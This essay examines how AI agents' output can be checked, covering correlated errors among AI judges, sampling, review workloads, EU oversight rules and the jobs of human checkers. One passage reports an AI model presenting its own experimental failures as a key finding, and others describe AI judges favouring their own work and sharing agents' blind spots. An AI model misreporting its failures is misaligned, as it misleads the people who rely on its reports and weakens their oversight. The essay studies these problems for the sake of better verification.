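| Good results rejected | 0 | 90 |
| Faulty results accepted | 50 | 10 |

Judge A is more accurate, but all its mistakes are on the agent's faulty work, because it gets the same things wrong as the agent. Judge B makes twice as many mistakes, at the same rate on good and bad work, but lets through only a fifth as many faults. If an expert spends GDPval's 404 minutes redoing each result that B wrongly rejects, using B adds about 600 hours of work and stops 40 more faults. B is then the better choice if a fault does more harm than losing 15 hours of work.

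An agent that can't recognise its own mistake is an extreme case of Judge A. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, but it set their text output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. According to Hong and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge with the same misunderstanding would have found the report convincing.

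Models also tend to favour their own work. In the November round of Epoch's tests, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes Jinming Yang and colleagues' study of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce this preference and could strengthen it.

Using a judge from another company helps only partly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave four models 46 difficult science questions, and all four got the same six wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer with high confidence. The sample is too small to show how common such shared errors are. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of model built to make decisions.

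Adding more judges runs into the same limit. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. If *n* judges have errors with correlation *ρ*, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For ten judges this gives about 3.5, which is the figure Hossain and colleagues report. A hundred judges would be worth about 4.6, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

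A similar loss occurs in peer review. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) reports that Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 conference submissions. Together, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. Their combined ratings were worth about as much as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers. Reading each other's reviews made the models' ratings more alike without bringing them closer to the human ratings. However, Wei and colleagues did not count weaknesses that only AI had noticed, and Kim and colleagues found many of those.

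Human reviewers differ from one another more than AI reviewers do. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, and two human reviewers in only 3%, so nearly all of the second human's criticisms were new. This advantage may be shrinking, as *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same paper have become more alike in content. The overlap also rose between reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written, so it's unclear how much of the change comes from AI.

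AI judges can miss a whole class of errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested them on medical notes and found that they were poor at noticing when a note left something out. If an agent omits a patient's allergy, for example, a judge that checks only what the note contains will not catch it. Five kinds of remedy, including more votes and different instructions, did not make the judges usable for finding omissions. In Biro's study, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients also missed omissions, but about as often as they missed factual errors.

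Catalini and colleagues build this danger into their model. Firms choose the cheaper of human and AI verification, and the price of AI verification falls toward zero as computing grows. Agents also drift away from what people want, and the drift speeds up by a factor *κ* when AI does the verifying, because the agent and the judge make the same errors. The model assumes that *κ* is far greater than 1. Hossain and colleagues' correlation of 0.21 suggests a milder effect, at least for judges in general, but it is an average over judges and so is weak evidence about a model that judges its own work.

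A firm can measure how much the judges' errors overlap on its own work. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out which errors the judges share. An expert has to supply those answers without seeing the AI's answers, or the expert's errors may resemble the judges'.

### AI that helps a checker

An automated judge can also help a human checker by pointing out possible faults and leaving the verdict to the person. This supports premise 6, because the expert stays in charge. The Swedish mammography trial is the best evidence that it can work, since radiologists with AI support found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. But the help is most useful if the person can tell the machine's good advice from its bad.

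*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) tried assisted checking on AI-made video advertisements. Automated judges flagged problems in each advertisement's script and scenes, such as garbled text on a package or a product that looked wrong. Five reviewers accepted or rejected the flags and could add problems of their own. For comparison, two reviewers checked 60 of the advertisements with the flags hidden.

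In the main round, the reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's flags about products. On a separate set of scenes, where people had labelled the faults without seeing the judge's output, only 46% of its flags were right. The gap may reflect automation bias, but faults were probably also more common in the main round, which would make a flag there more likely to be right. The judge flagged 70% of the scenes in that round and 47% in the labelled set.

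By a rough calculation, if the judge was equally good at telling faulty scenes from sound ones in both sets, and flagged more in the main round only because more scenes were faulty, at least 79% of its flags there were right. The reviewers would then have accepted slightly too few flags. If only 46% were right in the main round too, the reviewers accepted at least 29 of every 54 false flags, or more than half.

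The flags also made the reviewers' judgments more alike. When the flags were hidden, one of the two reviewers marked far fewer scenes as faulty than the other. With the flags visible, that reviewer marked 59% of scenes, close to the 64% that colleagues marked on the same advertisements. The reviewer may have learned to see faults from the flags, or may just have gone along with the judge. The judge had less influence on the script reviews, where the reviewers found most of the problems without help.

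With so few reviewers and no random assignment, the study can't show whether assistance improved their verdicts. A firm could find out by having reviewers judge a random tenth of the work before and after seeing the AI judge's flags, and asking an expert who never sees the flags to settle the cases where the two verdicts differ. The reviewers' first verdicts would also show which faults the AI judge never flags, which reviewers would have no reason to look for if they only responded to its flags.

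## Whether checking capacity can grow with the volume of AI work

Suppose ten experts can judge everything a firm's agents produce today. If output doubles every six months, in two years they can judge only a sixteenth of it. A firm that checks only a random tenth of the work still needs ten times as many reviewers when its agents produce ten times as much. Premise 7 therefore holds only if each expert can check far more than now, or if most results don't need an expert's check.

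### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini and colleagues argue that checking will fall behind, and base the argument on two costs that they define for every kind of task. The cost of automating task *i* is

$$c_A(i)=\frac{H_i}{K_C\,(A+K_{IP})}$$

where *H*<sub>i</sub> stands for the amount of information the task requires, *K*<sub>C</sub> is computing power, and *A* + *K*<sub>IP</sub> is the public and private knowledge that machines can use. A business strategy depends on many more facts than a web page does, so its *H* is higher. More computing power or knowledge makes every task cheaper to automate.

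The cost of verifying the result is

$$c_H(i)=w(S)\cdot\frac{t_i}{S}$$

where *S* is the expert's experience, *w*(*S*) is the wage that this experience commands, and *t*<sub>i</sub> is the feedback delay. The delay matters because the cost includes more than the time spent reading. Whoever approves a contract is responsible for it until events show whether it was sound, and the paper counts this period of liability as part of the cost. Experience lowers the cost because a seasoned lawyer can foresee how a clause will work out.

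Agents take over a task if automating it costs less than a person's wage. People can afford to verify the result if that costs less than a budget *B*, the most that anyone will pay to be sure of it. These two conditions divide all work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

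The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that agents can affordably do minus the share that people can affordably verify.

### The model with small numbers

As an invented example, suppose an economy has five equally common tasks. A person's wage is $60 per task, the verification budget is $120, experience is 10, and computing power times knowledge is also 10.

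| Task | *H* | Feedback delay | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page layout | 100 | 1 day | $10 | $6 | Safe Industrial |
| Monthly bookkeeping | 300 | 15 days | $30 | $90 | Safe Industrial |
| Liability clause | 400 | 700 days | $40 | $4,200 | Runaway Risk |
| Clearing a blocked drain | 2,000 | 1 day | $200 | $6 | Human Artisan |
| Company strategy | 5,000 | 1,000 days | $500 | $6,000 | Pure Tacit |

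Agents can do three of the five tasks affordably, and people can verify three, so the gap is zero. The verifiable share is 40%.

If computing power times knowledge rises tenfold, every task costs less than $60 to automate. Agents then do all the tasks, but people can still verify only three in five, so the gap between the two shares opens to 40 percentage points. The Runaway Risk Zone, the share of tasks that agents do but people cannot verify, doubles from 20% to 40%. The share that agents do and people can verify also rises, from 40% to 60%, because agents can now clear drains and anyone can see whether the water runs.

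Human experience may also decline, because automation removes the routine work that beginners learn from. If experience falls from 10 to 7, verifying the bookkeeping costs about $129, which is over budget, and the verifiable share drops back to 40%.

Training more experienced experts should then help, and the paper recommends it. But this lowers the cost of verification only if pay rises more slowly than experience. If experience rises by half and the wage doubles, verifying the bookkeeping costs $120 instead of $90. Catalini and colleagues hold wages fixed in one part of the paper, so experience makes verification cheaper. In another, they assume that wages outpace experience, which makes it more expensive. They don't estimate which assumption is correct.

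### Problems with the model

In the first set of numbers the gap was zero, yet agents were drafting liability clauses that nobody could afford to verify. This can happen because the Safe Industrial Zone is part of both totals and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\text{gap}=(\text{safe}+\text{risk})-(\text{safe}+\text{artisan})=\text{risk}-\text{artisan}$$

When the gap is calculated, the blocked drain, which can be verified but not automated, cancels out the liability clause, which can be automated but not verified. The gap would also be zero if half of all tasks were in the risk zone, like the liability clause, and the other half in the artisan zone, like the blocked drain, even though no task would be both automatable and verifiable.

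Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can even be negative, and that the danger comes from the risk zone. But they still use the gap to calculate *alignment*, a number *τ* between 0 and 1 for how well the agents' aims match people's. With constant conditions it settles at

$$\tau^*=\frac{T}{T+\eta\,\Delta m_+}$$

where *T* is the time people spend steering and verifying, *η* is the speed at which agents drift away from what people want, and Δ*m*<sub>+</sub> is the gap, or zero if the gap is negative. When the gap is zero, alignment becomes perfect, even in an economy where people can't afford to verify anything that agents do. Using the size of the risk zone in place of the gap would correct this.

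The model also treats unverified work as worthless. Suppose agents deliver 1,000 results, of which 900 are right, and people verify 200. The model counts only those 200 as useful output. Yet about 720 of the other 800 are right, and somebody will benefit from them. The 800 do more harm than good only if an average fault does more than nine times as much harm as a right result does good. That could be true of faults in liability clauses but is unlikely for faults in brochures. The paper's better argument is that buyers who can't tell good work from bad will pay less for all of it, which drives careful suppliers out of the market.

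*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) treats checking as a matter of degree. A worker who hands a task to an AI chooses how intensely to check it, from 0 to 1, at an expected cost of

$$C_a+C_v(s)+(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,C_w$$

Here *C*<sub>a</sub> is the cost of using the AI, *C*<sub>v</sub>(*s*) is the cost of checking with intensity *s*, *p*<sub>a</sub> is the chance that the AI is right, *φ*(*s*) is the share of errors the check finds, and *C*<sub>w</sub> is the cost of redoing the task. If the check finds every error, the formula is the same as the GDPval calculation for trying the AI once and redoing the failures. In it, a quick check that finds half the errors has some value, whereas in Catalini and colleagues' model a task is either verifiable or not.

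Part of the paper's conclusion is true by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution. Their example is a unit test, a small program that tests one piece of code. The 1.4 million assertions in Bun's test suite would count as execution, although they did much of the checking. Human verification is whatever remains, and it stays scarce because any part a machine can do stops counting as verification. A firm's need for experts depends on how much remains, which the definition doesn't determine.

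For premise 7, the model's most serious omission is the volume of work to be checked. Once a task is affordable to verify, the model counts all agents' work on it as verified, however many results they deliver. Limited human time slows growth in the model, because output requires human steering as well as execution, but it never causes an affordable check to be skipped. The paper says that "rationing and sampling is inevitable" as agents' output grows, but no equation in its core model produces this result.

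The worry still has some basis despite these problems. Computing power can grow much faster than the number of experienced lawyers, and even without the model it is clear that lawyers will be unable to review every contract in full once there are enough of them. But the model's equations make it seem more informative than it is about when this will happen and how much harm it will do.

It also mixes a scarcity of time to check work with a scarcity of capacity to bear risk. Reading the liability clause might take a lawyer an hour, so most of the $4,200 pays somebody to bear the risk for two years. An insurer with enough capital can bear that risk for thousands of contracts. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that Catalini expects a shift from software as a service to "liability as a service", with profits going to companies that understand the risks.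 Laws that make firms pay for their agents' mistakes would raise the budget *B* and so create demand for this insurance. But to set a price, the insurer has to know how often the agents fail.

### How many results need a check

A random sample can provide that number. If experts check *n* randomly chosen results and find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, the same as for *n* test cases without an error. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 results, a firm therefore needs about 3,000 checks that find no failures.

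At 109 minutes per check, the figure from GDPval, 3,000 checks take 5,450 hours, or more than three years of one expert's working time. But the firm has to do these checks only once for a stable system, however much work the system produces.

| Results delivered | Hours to judge every result | Checking time per result with a sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 18,000 | 33 minutes |
| 100,000 | about 182,000 | 3.3 minutes |
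| 1,000,000 | about 1.8 million | 20 seconds |

Reviewing all of a million results a year takes more than a thousand experts, while reviewing a sample takes three or four. With sampling, checking can keep up with almost any volume of AI work, but it will employ very few people.

By checking a sample, the firm can estimate how often its agents fail, but it will prevent few of the failures. If one result in 1,000 is faulty, a million results contain 1,000 faults. A sample of 3,000 will include about three of them, so the firm must be able to tolerate the other 997 or so.

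Good systems can also fail the test. An agent that fails once in 2,000 results is twice as reliable as the standard requires, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 checks without a failure. Even an agent that fails once in 10,000 has only a 74% chance.

The rule also assumes that experts notice every failure. If they catch only 44%, as the EduPanel experts did with planted errors, 3,000 checks that find no failures show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 440. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 6,800 such checks. The experts might catch an even smaller share, because people overlook more errors when errors are very rare, as they would be in such a sample.

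The saving depends most of all on the system staying the same. OpenAI published results for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and for GPT-5.6 in July. A firm that adopted each new model would need about 14 full-time experts to complete 5,450 hours of checks in three months, and by then the next model might be out. The failure rate can also jump without a change of model. If a statute changes, every new clause that relies on the old version will be wrong.

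A sample also gives weaker evidence about each kind of work when the work is varied. If 1% of an agent's results are tax advice, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 pieces of tax advice, which is enough to show only that their failure rate is below roughly 10%. Testing twenty kinds of work separately to the 1-in-1,000 standard would take 60,000 checks, or 109,000 hours.

Sampling is an impractical way to rule out rare disasters. To show that an agent causes a catastrophe less than once in a million results, experts would have to judge about three million results without finding one. A firm can guard against such disasters better by restricting what the agent may do, for instance by requiring a person to approve every payment above a certain amount.

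### Sending people only the uncertain cases

With random sampling, experts spend most of their time on correct results. A firm could instead send them the cases where they are most likely to improve on the AI. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) worked out how to choose those cases and tested the method on fact-checking.

Participants recruited online had to decide whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. The language model GPT-4o had already estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these estimates, so that about 70% of the statements with an estimate of 70% really were true. If the estimate is *x*, following the AI gives the right answer with probability

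$$\max(x,\,1-x)$$

In the first experiment, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and saw the AI's estimate every time. The researchers used these judgments to measure how often people were right at each value of *x*. People did better than the AI when *x* was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. At 0.5, where the AI could only guess, they were right 62% of the time.

A second experiment, with about 2,000 people, compared several ways of dividing the work. The figure for the AI alone comes from its estimates for all the statements.

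| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Having people check everything was worse than leaving everything to the AI, and dividing the cases between people and the AI was better than either. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases made almost no difference. People overruled confident estimates too often, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. This is the opposite of automation bias, but it also makes people poor checkers of a reliable AI.

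Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how a better AI would change the division of work. They replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web, and assumed that people would respond to each probability as they had in 2024.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% correct | 86.4% correct |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% correct | 86.7% correct |
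| Gain from using people (before rounding) | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Cases sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

A firm that sent people only 13.9% of the cases could handle about seven times as many cases with the same staff. But people would have to judge about 35 cases for every additional correct decision with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with the roughly 20 they had to judge with GPT-4o. If people decided every case with Sol's estimate available, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

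The participants were amateurs, and domain experts might add more. Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, because the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 supposed errors that the researchers examined. If that proportion held for all its supposed errors, Sol's true error rate would be about 5%.

The method also has requirements that much professional work doesn't meet. Calibrating an AI's confidence takes many past cases with known answers, which a firm won't have if it takes years to find out whether advice was sound. And when the AI is confident but wrong, its mistake goes out without anyone seeing it. The experiment counted every mistake equally, but a firm should also send people cases in which the AI is fairly sure but an error would have very serious consequences. The Swedish mammography trial used a cautious version of the method, in which the AI's risk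 score decided whether one or two radiologists read a scan, so a person saw every scan.

### Review queues in 2025 and 2026

Many organisations still ask people to review everything, and the reviewers are having trouble keeping up. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program awaiting approval.

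Since colleagues had begun writing code with AI, 56% of developers found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. Some 47% said they now more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said this happened less often. One cause was the size of the changes, with 60% receiving changes that were too large more often and 13% less often. Authors were also more often unable to explain their own changes. However, 47% said that descriptions now lacked necessary context less often, while 20% said they lacked it more often.

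Of the developers surveyed, 82% had used AI for reviewing, and most users thought it made their reviews better and faster. But they reported slightly more trouble keeping up than developers who hadn't used it. Newman and colleagues suggest that developers may turn to AI because they are overwhelmed. The survey records opinions at one company, and only about 9% of the people invited answered, so it may overstate the trouble if those with complaints were more likely to reply.

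In open-source software, AI reviewers may have increased maintainers' reviewing work. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied 689 project maintainers who began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer after its release in February 2025. After adopting it, these maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests than those who had not yet adopted it, with about 14% more review comments on each.

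Human contributors sent more changes in the first month, perhaps because they expected quick feedback, but later sent fewer than contributors to other projects. Changes from automated accounts kept increasing. Most of those accounts follow fixed rules and are not AI agents, so the study is weak evidence about the queues that agents create. Maintainers also chose whether to adopt the tool, and those who did may already have expected more work.

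An earlier study, *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), found that review was taking up the time of the people who knew their projects best. It compared core contributors to open-source projects with other contributors after the launch of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot. Core contributors reviewed about 6% more pull requests and submitted less code of their own. The paper reports a 42.9% fall in the code they submitted, but its regression coefficient of −0.357 implies about 30%, since e<sup>−0.357</sup> is 0.70.

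Submissions to scientific journals have grown similarly. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025, from 3.5 million to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%, to 3.1 million. On one large submission system, researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024.

Checking capacity may have stayed flat despite that fall, because the number of invitations more than doubled. If both changes happened over the same years, researchers accepted about as many reviews as before, or slightly more. The trend is also older than ChatGPT. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

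### How cheap work can reduce checking capacity

Achim offers a theory of why checking capacity might shrink as volume grows. In the model, researchers know how good their work is, but a journal's editor sees only how ambitious it looks. Ambitious work used to be hard to produce, so weaker researchers seldom attempted it, and the editor could infer something about a paper's quality from how ambitious it looked. When AI makes such work easy to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones.

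To discourage imitation, the editor in the model has to make ambitious submissions less rewarding, and so gives strong work too little scrutiny and weak work too much. Reviewers volunteer their time according to how much they expect to contribute to science, so they offer less of it as more of their effort goes to weak papers. Beyond a certain point, making papers easier to produce can reduce both the supply of reviewing and the amount of verified knowledge, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Neither would fall if the editor could observe quality directly.

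There is some evidence that appearance has become a worse guide to quality. Achim cites research by Kusumegi and colleagues in which manuscripts with more sophisticated writing were more likely to be published if people wrote them without a language model, but less likely if they used one. The theory fits volunteers better than employees, because employers can tell employees to keep reviewing. But employees can still review carelessly, and 56% of the developers in Newman's survey found code review more draining than before.

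In Achim's model, better information before the review relieves the bottleneck, and so do tools that let reviewers establish a paper's value faster. Fees that rise with a submission's apparent ambition can also deter imitators. The open-source project cURL, whose software transfers data over the internet, similarly removed an incentive for poor submissions in January 2026 by ending its rewards for reports of security flaws. AI-generated reports of little value had been taking up too much of its maintainers' time.

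Whoever produces the work can also make it easier to check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Suppose 200 people will rely on an agent's report and each needs 30 minutes to trace its main figures to their sources. If links to the exact passages reduce this to five minutes, they save the readers about 83 hours in total. An agent can add such links with little extra work. They are also safer than a written defence of the result. A reader can follow a link and find that the figure is wrong, while persuasive explanations led the untrained participants in the skin-cancer experiment to accept wrong answers.

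The developers in Newman's survey also favoured moving work back to the author, who would, for instance, go through an AI review and fix the problems it finds before asking a colleague. A firm could go further and charge each department for the time people spend reviewing its agents' work. In GDPval a review cost $86 on average. A department that had to pay this for every result would have a reason to order only work worth at least that much to it.

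## What kind of job the checker's role would be

A department that pays $86 for a review may be paying for skill, accountability or authority. Skill means that the reviewer catches errors that would otherwise be released. Accountability means that someone answers for the result if it is wrong. Authority means that the reviewer has the right to say what was wanted. The number of checking jobs, and whether checkers need to know the field, depend on which of these the department needs.

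### Three reasons to keep a person

A company's yearly accounts call for all three. An accountant notices that the agent has recorded a new machine as a repair. Lenders or the tax office can pursue whoever signs the accounts. The board decides how cautiously to estimate unpaid bills, within the limits that accounting rules allow.

If an automated judge becomes better than any accountant at finding errors, a company has no reason to pay an accountant to look for them. It still needs the accountant's signature for as long as the law requires one, and it still needs the board's decision. An AI system might predict that decision correctly nineteen times in twenty, but the board remains free to decide otherwise, even if it chooses badly.

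Accountability and authority therefore survive even if AI judges better than people, but they do less than skill to keep experts in work.

| Reason | What the person needs | If AI judges better | What the number of jobs depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Knowledge of the field and time to look | The reason disappears | How much work needs an expert's check |
| Accountability | Legal standing, and money or insurance to cover a loss | It lasts as long as the law wants a person | How many results one person may sign for |
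| Authority | A purpose of their own, or a mandate from whoever has one | It lasts | How many people have work done for them |

The authority to approve work seldom creates a separate job. Homeowners approve work on their own bathrooms without pay, and managers who approve work on others' behalf mostly do so as part of jobs they already have.

A checker can be paid to be accountable, but a fee of $86 per contract doesn't cover much liability. Suppose one contract in a hundred contains a fault that costs the client $50,000, and the reviewing lawyer finds half of these faults. The expected loss from missed faults is then $250 per contract, nearly three times the fee. A law firm or an insurer can cover that loss, but a lawyer who lives on review fees can't. The lawyer adds accountability by risking their licence, which a professional body can take away.

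### Rules that require a person

Professional sign-off rules make a named expert responsible for the work. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its citations, as two lawyers were in *Mata v. Avianca*. Such rules keep experts employed whether or not they are the best checkers available.

The European Union's AI Act has a broader rule on human oversight, which covers high-risk systems such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely with a button or something similar.

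The strictest part covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match unless two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and they err independently, 4% get past both. The real share will probably be higher, since both are looking at the same two faces. The two-person check doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

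An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. *Article 14* will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Accountability remains a reason for human checking even as AI improves, but lawmakers can delay or drop the requirement.

The rule may also require fewer checkers than its title suggests, because it does not say that a person must judge every result. A bank that makes 100,000 credit decisions a year would need about five full-time reviewers if people spent five minutes on each one. It could instead have one person watch for anomalies, with the power to overrule decisions and stop the system. The text seems to allow both arrangements, provided the oversight is proportionate to the risk.

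Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since flawed advice misled doctors in the Pakistani trial even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, objects that placing the duty on the provider does too little to address the system's design and the conditions of its use as causes of the bias. A provider can include a warning, but the bank using the system decides whether a reviewer gets five minutes per application or thirty seconds. Overseers also depend on the organisation using the system for training, authority and support, as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains.

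### When the checker mainly takes the blame

A person who signs for results without the means to judge them is in the position Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the system, even if the operator had little control over it.

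One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, wrongly concluded that there was too much water, and switched off the emergency pumps. Press coverage focused on human error, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that set off the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that designers, managers and regulators had determined what the operators could see and do.

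This doesn't excuse everyone who signs. The lawyers in *Mata* could have looked up each decision in a minute or two, and they were free to withdraw the filing. A checker deserves blame for a missed error only if they had the time and information to find it and the power to refuse the work.

In 2025, the publisher Hearst put out a summer reading guide that recommended books that did not exist. One freelance writer had produced almost all of the 64-page supplement and probably lacked the time to check it. A journalist who once compiled similar lists had worked as one of three interns, supervised by an experienced editor and supported by a fact-checking department. Doctorow, in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, infers that the freelancer's real job was to take the blame for a chatbot's mistakes.

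Doctorow doesn't know whether anyone told the writer to use AI. A book title is as easy to look up as a court decision, but if each page made ten claims that took three minutes each to check, checking the whole supplement would have taken 32 hours of paid work.

In Doctorow's terms, a "centaur" is a person with a machine as an assistant, and a "reverse centaur" is a person who assists a machine. Doctorow, working as a centaur, used a program to transcribe 30 hours of podcasts, searched the text for a half-remembered quotation, and listened to the original to check it. Both the freelancer and Doctorow were responsible for checking a machine's output, but only Doctorow controlled the pace.

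How reviewers are paid matters as well as how fast they work. *The Verification Shift* (2026), from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, warns that reviewers will approve work too readily if their employer rewards speed, and will check less carefully if errors have no consequences for them. It advises firms to hold reviewers accountable for errors that surface later, in rework, complaints or failed audits. This suits monthly bookkeeping better than liability clauses, because the reviewer of a clause may have left the firm before anyone disputes it. A firm could instead base part of reviewers' pay on the planted errors they find, as long as it also counts false alarms so that they don't gain by objecting to everything.

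### What the work pays so far

Translators faced this change early. In *post-editing*, software drafts a translation and a translator corrects it. If cheap drafts create work for people who can judge them, translation should be one of the first fields where we see it.

Job posts on the freelance platform Upwork give little sign of that. The data company Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects in 2025, and translation posts were down 20%, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). The drop in translation was not unusual, since posts fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing. The count doesn't show what translators earn or how much of the remaining work is post-editing. Upwork told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less.

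Many of those small customers presumably now use the AI's translation without having it checked. Some of them can't read the language it is in, so they need a judge more than most buyers do, but they have decided not to pay for one.

Work repairing AI output has grown. Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* summarises figures that Freelancer.com and Upwork gave to the Guardian. Freelancer.com's listings for correcting AI work rose 87% between August 2025 and June 2026, to 10,760 worldwide, and were most often for graphic design. Upwork reported 70% more such jobs than a year earlier. The platforms count different things, so the two rates aren't comparable.

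The numbers are still small. The 87% rise to 10,760 added about 5,000 listings, on a platform where the average project attracted 54 bids in 2025. By comparison, a study in *Management Science* found that posts for the most exposed writing and coding jobs fell 21% relative to less exposed ones within eight months of ChatGPT's release.

Clients and freelancers also disagree about what the repairs are worth. The illustrator Todd Van Linda turned down a client who offered him about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI-generated pictures for a children's book and expected each to take 15 minutes. At that pace, the job would have paid at least $133 an hour, twice his usual $65. But another freelancer, Nathan McConnell, needed two to three hours for each card of an AI-generated tarot deck. At two hours per picture, Van Linda would have earned $17 to $19 an hour.

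The freelancers who spoke to the Guardian disagree about how long such work will last. McConnell says AI still needs trained people to catch its mistakes. The writer and editor Kym Dunbar expects much of the work of making AI text sound human to disappear within five to ten years.

AI companies also hire people to grade what their models produce. ICWA's *Who serves whom?* describes contractors across Africa, Latin America and Asia who assess model responses. At the other end of the market, the graders are professionals. GDPval's cost figures work out to about $47 for an hour of judging and $54 for an hour of doing the work, though these are inputs to a calculation and may differ from what graders earn. They suggest that judging pays only slightly less per hour, but each task requires far fewer hours of it.

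The number of graders the economy needs depends on who does the testing. Experts would need about 109,000 hours to show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 results in each of twenty kinds of work. With a new model every three months, that is 436,000 hours a year, or full-time work for about 260 people. A thousand firms would employ 260,000 graders if each ran its own tests, but 260 would be enough if the company that sells the agent tested it for all of them. The real number would lie in between, because firms' work differs and some would not trust the seller's results.

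Some people have gained from the change. 虎嗅网 reports that the volume of Upwork services in which people use AI to enhance their own work grew 72% in a year. In its example, an experienced marketing consultant used AI to take on twice as many clients and charged 20% more per hour. Clients paid the consultant to take responsibility for a whole campaign, and judging the AI's drafts was only part of that work.

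### Fewer beginners, and later fewer judges

People learn to judge work largely by doing it. The accountant who recognises a late cheque has probably spent years matching payments. If agents take over the matching, fewer beginners will get that practice. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop, and in their model it leaves fewer people able to verify results in the future.

Each firm has a reason to let this happen, because training a beginner costs money now and a competitor may hire the resulting expert ten years later. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Airbnb's chief technology officer, argues in VentureBeat that whole fields could decay this way through individually sensible decisions. Al-Dahle adds that people might not notice for a decade, because models trained on the old experts' work would still do well on tests.

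An example with invented numbers shows how slow the effect would be. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, each of whom trained for ten years and then works for 25. Every year 40 retire and 40 replace them. If the intake of beginners drops by 19% today, the number of experts stays the same for ten years. It then falls by about eight a year until it settles at 810.

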